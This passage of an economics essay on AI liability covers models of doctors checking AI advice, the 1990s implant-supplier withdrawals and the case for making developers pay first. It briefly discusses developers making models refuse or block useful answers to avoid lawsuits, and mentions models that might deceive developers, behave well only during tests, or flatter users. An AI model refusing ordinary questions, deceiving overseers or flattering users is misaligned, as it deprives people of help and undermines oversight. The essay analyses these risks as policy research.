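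He also considers making the developer liable for accidents. If the law merely moves part of an existing bill from the shops to the developer, the developer raises its fees and everyone's safety work and profits stay the same. This is Coase's bargaining argument again, and it depends on the developer and the shops being able to negotiate over each other's safety work. Adding new liability, however, leads to more safety work if such work can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, it mainly makes AI less profitable, and investment in safety may fall.

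### Checking the answers or improving the model

In De Chiara and colleagues' model, a developer that is free of liability invests nothing in accuracy if customers cannot see how accurate its AI is. The model also considers whether customers check the answers. A professional, such as a doctor deciding whether to perform a risky operation, asks an AI system for advice. The system sometimes hallucinates, and its advice is then right only by chance. The doctor can pay to check the advice, but her check will miss some of the hallucinations.

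If the doctor is liable for harm to the patient, she checks the AI's advice whenever that is worth the effort and operates only when the expected benefit justifies the risk. If the developer is liable, the doctor may follow the advice too readily because someone else will pay. But if she worries about her reputation and knows she will not bother to check, she may become too cautious, avoiding the AI altogether and missing the chance to perform a useful operation.

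Holding the doctor liable therefore produces the best checking, while holding the developer liable leads it to invest in accuracy. De Chiara and colleagues find that the better choice can change as the AI improves. When the AI is only moderately accurate, checking prevents enough mistakes that it may be better to hold the doctor liable. Once the AI is so accurate that checking is no longer worthwhile, holding the doctor liable achieves little, but holding the developer liable still gives it a reason to make the AI more accurate.

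Better checking by doctors can make the AI worse by weakening the developer's incentive to improve it. Suppose the operation would harm 30% of patients, at a cost of $100,000 each, and the developer is liable. If doctors never check the AI's advice, improving its accuracy by one percentage point saves the developer $150 per patient. If they check and catch four out of five hallucinations, the same improvement saves only $30. The developer may then settle for a less accurate AI, even if a more accurate one would be better overall.

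An improvement in the underlying technology can also reduce the combined profits of doctors and the developer. If the AI becomes just good enough for doctors to stop checking it, the developer has to pay for mistakes the doctors would have caught, so it spends more on accuracy. In this economic model, combined profits also measure the benefit to society, because whoever is liable compensates the patient in full.

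A compromise would make the doctor liable unless she had checked the AI's advice. This rule leads to too much checking, since doctors check partly to escape liability. It also gives the developer no reason to improve the AI once it is so accurate that doctors stop checking, because the developer then owes nothing. De Chiara and colleagues note that dividing the liability would provide some of the benefits of both rules. But the developer invests less as the doctor's share grows, so the best division depends on whether checking or accuracy matters more.

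The case for downstream liability is weaker for the shop than for a hospital. A doctor can compare the AI's advice with the patient's test results, but nobody at the shop reads the assistant's answers before customers see them. The shop's only check is its safety filter, so the shop needs only enough liability to give it a reason to keep the filter on.

A developer can also accept liability voluntarily. In 2023, Microsoft promised to protect paying customers from copyright claims over its AI software's output. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can both encourage people to use an AI product and commit the developer to spending more on avoiding the harm. Microsoft's promise would not cover a customer poisoned by bad advice, but a developer confident in its model's safety could make a similar promise covering injuries.

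### The medical implant lawsuits

A company can also avoid liability by leaving a risky market, instead of preventing the harm or paying for it. Several large suppliers of materials for medical implants did this in the 1990s. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) studies what happened after they left.

In the 1980s, Vitek was the leading US maker of artificial jaw joints. The joints began to break apart and damage patients' bones, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then sued the chemical company DuPont, which had sold Vitek about five cents' worth of plastic for each implant and earned a few thousand dollars in total. DuPont faced 651 lawsuits. It won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost the company more than $40 million. Silicone suppliers also faced many lawsuits over breast implants.

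DuPont and several other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Implants were a tiny part of these companies' business, so they lost little by leaving the market.

Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, using 46,645 patents in 2,696 narrow technical categories. They left out jaw and breast implants so that the results would not simply reflect the failure of those products. Before 1990, patents for implants and for other devices followed similar trends. From 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others.

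Doctors and patients might have lost confidence in implants generally, which could also have reduced the number of patents. To test this, Galasso and Luo compared American implant makers with foreign ones, which faced similar demand but could more easily buy materials outside the United States. The American companies' implant patents fell relative to those of foreign companies, which suggests that the shortage of materials was an important cause.

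Patenting of the plastics used in implants did not fall, even at DuPont, because suppliers could still sell them for cars, textiles and electrical goods. It did not clearly rise either, so there is no sign that the lawsuits led suppliers to invent safer materials. Patents would not show whether suppliers tested existing materials more carefully, but a supplier that had left the implant market had little reason to do so.

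Fewer new implants may also have meant fewer dangerous ones. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices would have been worth at least $4.1 billion a year to patients, hospitals and manufacturers, but they warn that this figure does not fully account for injuries the devices might have caused.

Congress responded with the *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998*. It found that most devices contain materials "not designed or manufactured specifically for use in medical devices" (*21 U.S.C. § 1601*, 2023). The law protects suppliers of raw materials and components that take no part in designing, testing or producing the implant, as long as the material is not defective. A supplier can ask a court to dismiss a claim before it has spent years defending itself. Suppliers can still be liable if they also make or sell the implants or if they fail to meet the specifications in their contracts.

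The recovery took time. Clinica's *New law taking time to improve availability of biomaterials to device manufacturers* reported only a modest improvement in the year after the law passed. In Galasso and Luo's data, implant patents returned to their earlier level relative to other devices about four or five years after the law passed.

Galasso and Luo mention that something similar could happen in AI, because large companies supply general-purpose technology to start-ups that may go bankrupt if their products hurt someone. If a developer earns only a few hundred dollars a year from a small medical start-up but a single claim could cost it millions, it might refuse to serve any medical companies, including careful ones.

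But the developer in the cleaning-product case has much more to do with the harm than DuPont had with the jaw implants. Vitek chose the plastic, decided how to use it and designed the joint. The developer's general-purpose model produced the false answer, and only the developer could correct that model. Giving advice is also one of a language model's main uses, so a developer whose model refused every risky subject would lose much of its business. A publisher that sells its archive to a developer is more like DuPont, since it supplies a small part of the material and does not design the product. A law like the 1998 one would suit publishers and chip makers better than developers.

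Liability does not always discourage innovation. Galasso and Luo describe 1993 research by Viscusi and Moore, which found that large American companies with higher liability insurance costs tended to spend more on research and development. Galasso and Luo's own 2017 study found that medical device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' liability for malpractice. One explanation is that liability creates demand for inventions that prevent injuries. *Managing Medical Device Liability Through Innovation* (2023) gives the examples of retractable-needle syringes and child-resistant medicine caps. A supplier is more likely to respond to liability with a safer product if it can control the danger and would lose a lot by leaving the market. Both are usually true of an AI developer whose model gives bad advice.

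### The case for making developers pay first

The evidence provides some support for developer-first liability. Under this rule, an injured person could collect the whole loss from the developer, which could then reclaim part of it from a careless deployer or user. The argument runs as follows:

1. Correcting a general-purpose model protects the customers of every business that uses it.
2. A developer will not correct its model unless it expects to gain more than it spends.
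3. Many deployers cannot tell how safe a model is, so they will not pay enough extra for a safer one.
4. Many deployers also cannot pay for the harm they cause, so making them liable does not put enough pressure on them or on the developer.
5. A developer that has to pay first will correct its model whenever that is cheaper than paying for the harm.
6. Therefore injured people should be able to collect from the developer first.

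The first premise is convincing for a mistake that a model repeats wherever it is used, such as the claim that two cleaning products are safe to mix. It is much less convincing when the danger comes from how a business uses the model. A developer cannot make a hospital's staff check an AI's diagnosis, so it matters that the developer could recover money from a careless hospital. The third premise is true of the shop but less true of a large bank with its own testing team. The fifth premise ignores the possibility that the developer will withdraw from the market, as DuPont did.

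Withdrawal can take the form of excessive refusals. Suppose 10,000 people ask an assistant which cleaning products they should keep apart. A correct answer is worth $5 to each person, or about $50,000 in total, but one person gets a wrong answer and suffers an injury that costs $20,000. The answers do more good than harm, but if the developer earns one cent per answer, it makes $100 and has to pay $20,000. If correcting the mistake costs more than $100, the developer will probably stop answering, and people may mix the products without any advice.

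Competition partly limits this problem, because shops do not want an assistant that refuses to discuss the goods they sell. A fault rule would also help, since a developer that had tested its model properly would not have to pay for any mistakes that remained. These are reasons to be cautious about strict liability for useful answers, but not to excuse a developer that never tested its model.

Liability may also discourage testing if, as Ramakrishnan fears, claimants use a developer's own test results against it. Strict liability reduces this problem, because an injured customer can win without those results and the developer saves money by finding its model's mistakes first. The results could still lead to punitive damages. Legislators could bar claimants from using certain test results, but that would take evidence away from the people who need it most. Requiring developers to run specific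 tests and give the results to a regulator seems better, although it would not cover dangers the regulator had not thought of.

Developer-first liability would put particular pressure on developers that release their models' weights. They often charge nothing for a download, so they cannot add the expected cost of accidents to the price, and they may not know whom to recover money from. Tsoy's work gives some support for this. In his model, a business that uses an open-weight model generally ends up with less safety training in total, because no developer does additional safety work for it.

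However, open-weight models also help people study AI safety. The experiments with bad medical and legal advice described earlier used open models, so outside researchers could fine-tune them and examine their internals. A rule that stopped developers from releasing weights could reduce alignment work by others. It would be better to hold a developer liable only for serious dangers that it should have found before release and that the release made noticeably worse.

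Money that developers spend on legal defence does not make their models safer. DuPont spent $40 million on its defence, about $61,000 per lawsuit, despite complete success at trial. Lawsuits over AI could cost more, because tracing an answer to its source may require access to training data and new training runs. Early dismissal would help parties that could not have prevented the harm, such as forum writers. It would be less appropriate for a developer, because the customer may need the developer's records to find out whether the developer was careless.

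These objections mostly concern how much developers should have to pay and in which cases. They do not show that shops would do the upstream work instead.

### Alignment work that liability misses

Liability is most likely to encourage work that prevents frequent, visible injuries to identifiable people, such as testing a model's answers about household chemicals. Hospitals record these injuries, victims can sue, and the developer can measure how often its model gives dangerous answers before and after a correction. Liability can also encourage developers to filter training data if they can show that filtering reduces such answers.

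Even then, after paying the customer, the developer may find it cheaper to avoid the next lawsuit by blocking every answer that mentions the two products than by aligning the model. That would prevent the same accident, but the model would still state its other errors just as confidently. Training it to express doubt when it is unsure might prevent many more accidents, but no single claim would cost the developer enough to justify the work.

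Liability also gives developers too little reason to do research that helps their competitors. Suppose a method for detecting false safety claims would cost $10 million to develop and would save each of five developers $4 million in damages. The method would save $20 million in total, but the developer that paid for it would save only $4 million, whether it published the method or kept it to itself. No developer would do the research alone, even if each had to pay for all the harm its own model caused. The companies could share the cost, or a government could pay for the research.

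Liability gives developers less reason to work on catastrophic risks than on smaller ones, because a developer cannot pay more than it owns and there may be nobody left to sue it. Tsoy leaves catastrophic risks out of his analysis and considers only smaller errors that more training data can reduce, so his encouraging results give us no reason to expect customers to pay for protection against a catastrophe. A shop that wants accurate answers about bleach has little reason to pay for research on whether a future model might deceive its developer.

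Some research also has value before anyone can connect it to an injury. Suppose two models answer every test question equally well, but researchers understand how one reaches its answers and know little about the other. The first is probably safer to build on, because its developer is more likely to notice if a later version starts behaving well only during tests. If neither model has hurt anyone, liability gives the developer no immediate reward for that understanding. Liability encourages the research only if the developer's managers expect future claims and believe the research will help prevent them.

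Slow harms are easy for a company to ignore. If a developer expects to pay $100 million in 20 years and discounts future costs by 10% a year, it will value that liability at about $15 million today. The managers responsible may have left by then, and the company may no longer exist. The harm may also be hard to prove. If a chatbot's constant flattery gradually makes millions of people worse at recognising bad advice, each may lose a little money or make a few poor decisions over many years. Hardly any could show a court which decisions they would have made differently without the chatbot.
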